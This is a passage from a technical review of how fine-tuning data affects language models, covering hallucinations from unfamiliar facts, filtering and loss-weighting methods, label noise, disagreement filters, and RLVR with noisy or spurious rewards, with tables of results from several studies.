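| Training examples | Test accuracy at peak (%) | Test accuracy after 50 passes (%) | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
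| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, the model failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt at temperature 0. MaybeKnown facts were better training data than HighlyKnown ones. At peak accuracy, training on them instead raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown questions. Training can make a model more consistent on facts it gets right only sometimes, but there is little room for improvement on facts it already gets right every time.

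At peak performance, training on the natural mixture worked as well as training on MaybeKnown facts alone, even though about a third of the mixture was Unknown facts. A developer who can stop training at the peak therefore gains little from filtering. The peak may be hard to find in ordinary instruction tuning, because the data covers many tasks and performance on them peaks at different times.

### Newer models and separate kinds of fact

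The 2024 experiment used a single model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated its main comparison in 2026 with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. On HighlyKnown facts left out of training, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers trained it on known facts only, accuracy stayed near 96%. The other models followed the same pattern.

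It is hard to know which real facts a model saw in pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. The model learned about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, which is further training on ordinary text, in this case short biographies. Facts about half of those 2,000 were used as the known training examples, and facts about the other half were used as test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

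This design made one kind of fact unknown to the model while the other three stayed known. When the fine-tuning data gave the birth years of people the model did not know, accuracy on the test people's birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on the other kinds of fact fell only slightly. With Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model, accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell by an average of 74% of its original value, so size alone did not prevent the drop.

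The share of unknown examples in the whole dataset was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. For one kind of fact, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples with unknown ones. Accuracy fell slowly at first if the remaining known examples of that kind stayed in the training set, but it fell sharply even at low replacement rates if they were removed. At a rate of 5%, the unknown examples made up less than 2% of the training set. Removing the known examples also left the model with far fewer examples of that kind to train on, which may explain part of the drop. However, accuracy also fell on a separate set of real-world questions, where having fewer training examples of that kind is a less likely cause.

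The damage also spread from one task to another, mainly to tasks with similar wording. The researchers trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as naming the field that a person's subject belongs to, then tested it on reworded versions of each task. Performance fell by 18.8% when the test question had similar wording and the same meaning, by 16.6% when it had similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% when it had the same meaning in different words.

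### Why would a true fact damage other facts?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. Their evidence is that the harm extended to types of questions that were not in the training data. For instance, learning where a place is could make the model worse at saying who founded an unrelated company.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more specific account. A model can't easily connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers unfamiliar questions tend to have. If it predicts the same distribution of answers for every unfamiliar question, the best choice is the distribution that minimises total loss over the unfamiliar examples. With negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, this is how often each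 answer occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this distribution for any unfamiliar question.

The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. In another test, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity.

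This is strong evidence about what a model does when it is unsure. It explains less well why a model would forget a fact it used to recall every time, since a question about that fact should still be familiar.

Dang and colleagues examined whether changes in attention caused the errors. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less attention to the person's name when it began its answer, and its accuracy fell. *PRISM* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress cues specific to the subject and produce generic but plausible answers. To test whether the change in attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected kind of fact and on the real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, attention to names fell even further than it had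 without the penalty. The researchers explain that the penalty also blocks the extra attention to names that training on known facts would normally produce. But because accuracy on these questions recovered while attention to names fell, the loss of attention can't be the whole mechanism.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* favours interference between similar names as the explanation for why learning new facts reduces accuracy on known ones. The researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million assembled names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the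 model learned.

The paper explains this by treating the model's memory as a table of associations. Each subject has a vector k that represents it, and learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer to an old question by

change in score = η × (push towards that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. Two subjects at right angles would not affect each other. A test with 10,000 new facts and four types of name supports the predicted order. As the average similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss on known facts rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

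The researchers think a general habit of unsupported answering can't easily explain these results, because both groups of places trained the model to give unfamiliar answers. But a model can easily tell a random identifier from a place name, so it could learn to guess only for identifiers. The experiment shows convincingly that similarity matters and that the number of new facts alone does not determine the damage. It doesn't rule out a habit of guessing that spreads to questions similar to those in the training data. Such a habit would also fit Dang and colleagues' finding about wording.

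### Dropping unknown facts or relabelling them

With short factual questions, dropping Unknown examples prevents the late fall in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown, the model trained this way was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at the peak and after 50 passes through the data. At the peak it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original answers. Relabelling therefore suits a developer who considers a wrong answer worse than no answer.

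Real instruction data is harder to filter because one long response can mix known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) splits each response into separate claims and tests whether the base model can recall each one. In its method, Recall Rewrite, the base model answers five questions about each claim, twice each. The method keeps a claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Another language model then rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

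The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. They also tested UNIT_cut, a filter that takes less compute and keeps a claim if the base model gives it a high enough probability in context. The table shows the number of correct claims they found and the number of wrong claims, which is calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Refusals |
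|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| UNIT_cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed most of the errors but also about half of the correct information, mainly because the model refused to write half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues' headline factuality score counts a refusal as fully correct, so its rise from 34.1 to 76.4 overstates the improvement. UNIT_cut removed about a third of the errors and almost none of the correct claims, which may suit many developers better.

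A follow-up experiment varied the share of known claims in the training responses while keeping the prompts and the 302 training refusals the same. In the model's biographies, 51.8% of claims were correct when all the factual claims in training were known, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' regression, this evidence suggests that the harm isn't proportional to the share of unknown claims, although the responses with no known claims were also shorter.

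Refusals followed the same pattern. The model trained on the all-known version refused 214 of the 500 requests, while the other two refused 13 and 4, even though all three had seen the same number of refusals in training. Kang and colleagues' account would predict this, because in the all-known version refusals were the main response the model saw to questions beyond its knowledge, while in the other two versions many such questions came with confident answers.

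### Weighting facts and training in stages

Dropping a fact discards whatever use it had, so Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) give it less weight in training instead, a method they call *KaFT*. They asked base models each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions 100 times, using ten orders of the options and ten samples for each order. They divided the questions into four equal groups by how often the model was right. Their loss gives the least-known group a weight of 0.1, the next group 0.5, and the two best-known groups 1. The table shows average accuracy on six medical tests.

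| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Least-known quarter dropped | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.3 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA3-3B | 45.3 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 48.3 |

Weighting beat dropping by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers chose the weights that did best on medical tests, so the true advantage may be slightly smaller. When they trained LLaMA3-8B on history, engineering or law instead, dropping the least-known quarter did worse than ordinary SFT in every case, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, while weighting still did better by about a point. This is evidence against the simple rule of dropping what the model doesn't know.

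KaFT also supports the finding about partly known facts. In training runs on one quarter of the data at a time, the second-best-known quarter gave better results than the best-known one for all four models. Training on only the least-known quarter gave far worse results, with LLaMA3-8B averaging 27.2%, compared with 54.4% for a random quarter. On the main medical test, the LLaMA3-8B trained on the least-known quarter scored between 25% and 29% on every group of questions, however well the base model had known them, which is about the score expected from guessing among four options.

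However, the least-known quarter may not represent unknown facts well. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question should guess correctly about 25% of the time. If it gets a question wrong almost every time, it is more likely that the model firmly prefers another answer or that the answer key is wrong. Training on this quarter could therefore do damage as much by contradicting what the model has stored as by adding something new.

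In *Gradual Learning*, Li and colleagues tried to use unknown facts by postponing them. They fine-tuned a model on MaybeKnown facts, sorted all the facts again, and then trained on those that were now MaybeKnown, mixed with a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones. Qwen2-7B scored 29.9% before training, 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. LLaMA3-8B went from 31.6% to 39.2% and then 39.6%. Further rounds did not help Qwen2.

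The method assumes that practice on some facts makes related ones easier to recall. After the first stage, 10.7% of the facts that Qwen2 had known weakly or not at all had moved to a higher category, although none of them had been in the training data. But about 5% moved up when the researchers repeated the test on a model without this training, so nearly half of the apparent progress may be due to chance. Training only on partly known facts also did some harm, as about 9% of the HighlyKnown facts fell to the two lowest categories, while none did in the repeat test.

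### Adding facts and drawing out facts

One objection to all these filters is that fine-tuning can't teach a model anything new if the developer removes every fact it doesn't know. This hardly matters if the aim is to draw out what the model already knows, but it is a problem for a hospital that wants to teach the model a new drug protocol.

One answer is to keep the new facts and protect the old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* does this with self-distillation. The researchers train the model on known facts for one pass and save a frozen copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions:

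loss = NLL + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ current model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, accuracy on other known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 without the penalty, while the share of new facts the model learned dropped by less than 1.5 points. When new facts are unwanted, training only the attention layers protects known facts similarly. A model trained this way learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones.

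Self-distillation also protected known facts when the model was trained on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. After ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation. Relative to the base model, accuracy fell 2.6 points with ordinary SFT and rose 3.1 points with self-distillation. Self-distillation also scored slightly higher on a test of instruction following.

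KnownPatch, from Dang and colleagues, changes the order of the data instead. The model trains on unknown facts first and on a small number of known ones at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people was close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and consistently higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. The method helped even when the final examples left out the kind of fact that had caused the damage. A developer who wants to keep the new facts would still need to check that the model can recall them after the last stage.

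Another answer is to add facts before fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to teach facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn one reliably and SFT datasets are comparatively small. They recommend continued pretraining or retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Dang and colleagues used repetition and paraphrase to teach their models facts before fine-tuning. They rewrote each biography used for known training examples 50 times, and each one used for testing between 5 and 50 times. After fine-tuning on questions about other people, the model answered between 44% and 65% of the questions about the test people, depending on the kind of fact, although it had only read about them and had never practised answering questions about them. Slocum and colleagues took the same approach further with the 40,000 documents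 per claim described earlier.

However, continued pretraining can cause the same damage as SFT. Dang and colleagues gave their models a second round of continued pretraining, using new facts written as questions and answers. With a small dataset and few updates, the harm was mild. With ten times as much data, accuracy on known birth years was 13.0% when the added birth years were new to the model and 81.7% when they were already known. The researchers think the larger number of updates caused the greater harm. They didn't test whether varied prose would have been safer than questions and answers, so a hospital that adds its protocol through continued pretraining should still test whether the model answers correctly about the hospital's older drugs.

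## How much does prior knowledge protect a model from wrong answers in the data?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that wrong answers do less harm to a model that already knows the right ones. A base model's knowledge can protect it from errors it would not have made itself, but ordinary SFT makes poor use of that knowledge. Prior knowledge offers little protection when the data contains the same errors the model already makes.

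### Flipped labels

As described earlier, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared wrong labels with typing and grammar errors. It fine-tuned three models on 10,000 Yelp reviews, and the table shows how accurately each model then classified reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
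|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

Typing and grammar errors barely mattered, and flipping a fifth of the labels lowered accuracy by less than four points. Flipping 40% did much more damage, and stronger models didn't reliably lose less. Only Qwen2 could do the task before training, with an accuracy of 70.0%. Llama-2 and GPT-2 scored about 1% or less, presumably because they didn't answer in the expected format. Yet Qwen2 lost the most when 40% of the labels were flipped, and it finished 12 points below its untrained score. It also lost the most in question answering, where its score fell by 18.3 points, compared with 11.8 for Llama-2 and 3.9 for GPT-2.

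The comparison between models is weak, though. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small added matrices in the other two, a method called QLoRA. When they trained GPT-2 with similar added matrices, it scored 73.9%, close to the 75.5% in the table, so the method made little difference for that model. The choice of labels to flip mattered more. The 75.5% comes from flipping labels selected for their influence on the model, while flipping random labels gave 82.3%.

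Three more Llama-2 runs at 40%, using different random seeds (which change details such as the order of the data), reached accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. That range is wider than any gap between the models, so the experiment can't rank them by their resistance to wrong labels.

In principle, even 40% of flipped labels need not lower accuracy. If the flips are random, a model that matches the frequencies in the data, as training with NLL favours, gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and still predicts it. The damage must come from something else, such as memorising individual wrong labels or unstable training. The study cites earlier work showing that neural networks learn the clean pattern before they memorise wrong labels, which is a reason to stop training early. It also cites a finding that BERT, an older language model, was robust to artificial label noise but much less robust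 to realistic errors, which tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of example.

### A loss that trusts the model

Li and colleagues tested whether a different loss could make better use of a model's prior knowledge. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, using either NLL or their −p loss, which gives less weight to answers the model assigns low probability. Both models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning.

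| Model | Before training | Clean labels, NLL | Clean labels, −p | Noisy labels, NLL | Noisy labels, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

Training on noisy labels with NLL reduced both models' accuracy almost to chance, while training with −p still improved it. To see why, consider a simplified case with two options, and suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 and the wrong one 0.03.

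| Label in the dataset | Probability of that label | Gradient under NLL, 1 − p | Gradient under −p, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| Wrong | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.029 |

Under NLL, one wrong label pulls as hard as 32 right ones. If 20% of the labels on such questions are wrong, their combined pull is 0.194, against 0.024 from the right labels, so the model becomes less sure of the right answer. Under −p, a wrong label pulls as hard as a right one, so at the same 20% error rate the right labels outweigh the wrong ones four to one from the start.

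But this doesn't explain an accuracy of 27%. As with the flipped reviews, the model should learn to give the right answer a probability of 0.8 and still choose it every time. Li and colleagues say only that they added "small amounts of label noise" and give no rate. If the noise was light and random, the collapse is much larger than the flipped-label experiment would suggest, since making 20% of the labels wrong there lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2 by less than four points. Either the noise was heavier or less random than the description suggests, or the NLL runs failed for another reason. The test is therefore better evidence that −p can protect a model than that NLL usually does severe damage.

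When every label is right, that protection hurts training, because −p gives little weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability, and those are the answers that correct it. In the columns for clean labels, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points and the 7-billion-parameter model, which had more to learn, lost 4.8.

### Finding wrong labels by disagreement

Another way to use a model's knowledge is to have it answer each question before training and compare its answers with the labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a 2023 method of this kind called LAFT. ChatGPT predicts a label for each example, and LAFT sorts the data into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups, mostly by whether the prediction matches the existing label. It then trains on each group differently.

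Agreement with a single answer is a crude test, so developers often refine it. They may take a vote among several models, or among several answers from one model. They may also distrust a label only if the model strongly prefers a different answer. RobustFT (Luo et al., December 2024) combines these ideas and applies them to free-form responses as well as labels. It uses several model-based checkers to look for faulty responses, has a model rewrite those responses with the help of similar examples judged reliable, and uses an entropy score to select which rewrites to keep.

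Since 2025, much of the work on this idea has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each question, and software rewards those that match a reference answer. Some versions have no answer key and use the model's own most common answer as the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such rewards.

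### The corrections a disagreement filter removes

When a model disagrees with a label, the label or the model may be wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 four-option questions. The model answers 20% of them wrongly, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 kept | 80 removed |
| Model wrong | 180 removed | About 7 kept and 13 removed |

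A filter that removes every example whose label differs from the model's answer cuts wrong labels from 10% of the dataset to about 1%. However, it removes 273 examples, and 180 of them had correct labels. Those 180 were the only examples that could have corrected the model's mistakes. The remaining examples are 720 questions the model could already answer and seven where the label and the model's answer are the same wrong answer.

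If the model is wrong on a fraction m of the questions and the labels are wrong on a fraction e, a filter that removes examples where the two disagree will remove m(1 − e) correct labels and about e(1 − m) wrong ones. It removes more wrong labels than correct ones only if e is larger than m. This filter therefore makes most sense when the labels are less reliable than the model, but a developer usually fine-tunes on a task because the model is not yet reliable at it.

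The filter does even worse if the dataset's errors resemble the model's, which may happen when a similar model wrote the answers. In the extreme case, all 100 wrong labels match the model's own wrong answers. The filter then keeps all of them and removes 100 correct labels, which raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 11%.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a published set of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to mathematics problems, all of which disagreed with the answer key. GPT-5 Pro listed all the acceptable answers to each problem, and software and a second model compared the disputed answers with that list. At least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original check had missed an equivalent form. The model was therefore wrong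 in roughly five out of six disagreements, so a filter that removed the labels that differed from its answers would have removed mostly good labels.

Other datasets are much less reliable. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, which pairs English questions with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. A competent model could easily make fewer mistakes than that, and if it did, most of its disagreements with the labels would come from bad labels.

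### Confidence, votes and outside checks

Defenders of disagreement filters can reply that a filter should act only when the model is confident. Suppose the model in the worked example is confident on 700 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 21 of those. A filter limited to the 700 removes about 69 of the 100 wrong labels and 19 of the 180 correct labels that would fix the model's errors. This is a much better trade-off than filtering all 1,000 questions. The −p loss does something similar without a cut-off, and its results on OpenBookQA are the best evidence that the approach can work.

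This reply depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. Such a filter still removes corrections to the model's most confident mistakes. These may be the most important corrections, since a user has no warning that the model is unreliable on those questions.

Voting helps if the voters make different mistakes. Three independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time produce a wrong majority at most 10.4% of the time. Even at that error rate, the filter would only about break even when 10% of the labels are wrong. In practice, models' errors overlap. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Errors overlap even more among repeated answers from one model. In another study, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and on 73%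 of those from the harder AIME 2024 competition.

A third reply is to use disagreement only to choose which labels to check, and to check them with something other than the model. This reply has the strongest evidence, although most of it comes from RLVR. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepted a majority answer only if a computer-checked proof supported it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it did about as well as training with the true answers. One model scored 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

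Even an inaccurate outside checker can help if the developer uses it to weight answers instead of removing them. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that one automatic checker approved were correct. Giving the approved answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the checker to remove answers made results worse.

Zhu and Kang trained five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters on 600 original BIRD examples and on a version in which the errors were corrected rather than the examples dropped. Training on the corrected data gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. The errors were ordinary human mistakes, and the largest models should have known a good deal about database queries, so prior knowledge alone was not enough to protect them.

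### Rewards for wrong answers

RLVR protects a model from some wrong labels automatically. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the reward for each answer with the average for all the answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the dataset gives "Lyon" as the capital of France and the model answers "Paris" all 16 times. Every answer gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. In SFT, the same label would produce a gradient of nearly the maximum size.

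Gupta and Joshi report an example of this protection from a study that used majority answers as labels. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a label was wrong, most of the model's wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. The protection disappears when the model often gives the same wrong answer as the label, because training then rewards the mistake.

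Some results seemed to show that the labels hardly mattered. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had given | 24.1 |
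| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Wrong and random rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models and often made them worse. Smaller models were also less likely to gain from these rewards. Shao and colleagues concluded that training was bringing out abilities Qwen already had. They pointed to its tendency to write code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, Qwen's answers were 60.9% accurate when they contained code and 28.0% accurate when they didn't. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

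Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation, that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test released after the Qwen model, its rate was 0%. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers in place of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

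Contamination explains why the model had memorised answers to bring out, but not how random rewards could bring them out. One possible explanation is a feature of GRPO called clipping, which the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also favours. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, typically to 20% of its starting value in either direction. Under random rewards, clipping on average pushes the probability back up when it has fallen below the lower limit and back down when it has risen above the upper one. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping only ever pushes it upwards. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel out. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident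 about, including a memorised answer.

This account is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats random rewards under clipping mainly as a change in how varied the model's outputs are, and argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's. That doesn't rule out memorised test problems, but more recent evidence also suggests that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the same OLMo model on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One version was saved at the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data.

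| Version that wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Only the model differed within each row, so this is unusually direct evidence that the effect of a training signal depends on the model. But it doesn't justify training on random rewards. With answers from the earlier version, the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. A developer would need correct answers to identify the good run.

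Zhu and Kang retested the claim that wrong labels work almost as well as right ones. They had rechecked the published dataset that Shao and colleagues used for their wrong-answer reward, and some of its "wrong" labels were actually correct. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. The model trained on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the one trained on correct labels, and no higher than one rewarded only for using the right format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

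These labels were the model's own mistakes, so GRPO's automatic protection didn't apply. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones because it was already likely to give those answers, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The trained model still did better than the base model with a single attempt at each problem, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower, which suggests that training had made it repeat its most likely answers at the expense of others.

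They also tried random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number between 1 and 1,000, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Random rewards, which produced gains, differ because a coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, whereas a random label almost never rewards a right answer. The drop is more surprising in light of the "Lyon" example, since the model should rarely guess a random number. One possible explanation is that dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare lucky guess a large effect. If just one of 16 answers matches, its advantage is about 3.9.

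Occasional random mistakes in the rewards do much less harm. Gupta and Joshi summarise their effect with the quantity

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

which is the gap in average reward between a right answer and a wrong one. If a checker gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, J is 0.2. Right answers still earn more on average, so the model should learn the right thing more slowly. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Corrections to the training algorithm that assume random errors can help in such cases, but Zhu and Kang found that one of them failed on labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when they told it the exact error rate.

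But the formula doesn't account for which model is being trained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30% of the questions. At that noise level, J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the tolerance they report may reflect Qwen more than language models in general.

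## Do stronger base models gain more from filtering?

If what counts as noise depends on what a model already knows, a model that knows more might gain more from removing it. Yang and colleagues found that XTF, their filter for single tokens, had a clearer effect on larger models in their code experiments, and they believe this is because stronger base models can make better use of it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a model that already knows a topic well gains more from a loss that gives unlikely tokens less weight. It doesn't show the same for dropping whole examples, and in pretraining, the larger models tested so far eventually did best with no filter.

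In theory, stronger base models could gain either more or less from filtering. A stronger model already predicts more of the dataset, so a filter has more redundant material to remove, and the model's predictions are a better guide to which tokens are mistakes. But noise may harm a stronger model less, and the model has fewer errors left to correct.

### XTF's gains at each size

On code, XTF added at most 5.6 points when a model had one attempt at each problem and 6.3 points when it had ten. Yang and colleagues chart those results but give exact accuracies for four other tasks. The table shows the gain on each, which is accuracy after training with XTF minus accuracy after ordinary SFT. Full training updates all of a model's parameters, while LoRA trains only small added matrices. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained on a stronger model's output.

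| Model | Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Medicine (PubMedQA) | Finance (FiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Full | 4.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3B | Full | 14.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 8B | Full | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 8B | LoRA | 3.4 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Full | 14.1 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA | 2.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
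| DeepSeek 1.5B | Full | 13.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Full | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | LoRA | 10.5 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | LoRA | 12.7 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

All 40 gains are positive, so XTF helped at every size, but on GSM8K the gains don't rise with size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gained about three times as much as either the smaller or the larger one, and with full training the smallest DeepSeek model gained twice as much as the 7-billion-parameter one. The finance results fit the claim better, with gains near zero for the smallest Llama and near 10 points for the largest DeepSeek model. But the smallest Llama was right only 0.4% of the time after ordinary SFT, so it may have been too weak at the task for any filter to matter.

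The training setup in these comparisons also changes with model size. Yang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 500 examples, the 3-billion one on 1,000, and every model of 7 billion or more on 3,000. They lowered the learning rate as size increased. They used only full training for models of up to 3 billion parameters and only LoRA for the 14-billion one. The LoRA runs made five passes over the data, while most of the full training runs made three.

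The training method alone can change the gain as much as any difference in model size. Mistral 7B gained 14.1 points on GSM8K with full training and 2.2 with LoRA. On the medical questions, Llama 8B gained more with LoRA (13.7 points) than with full training (7.7).

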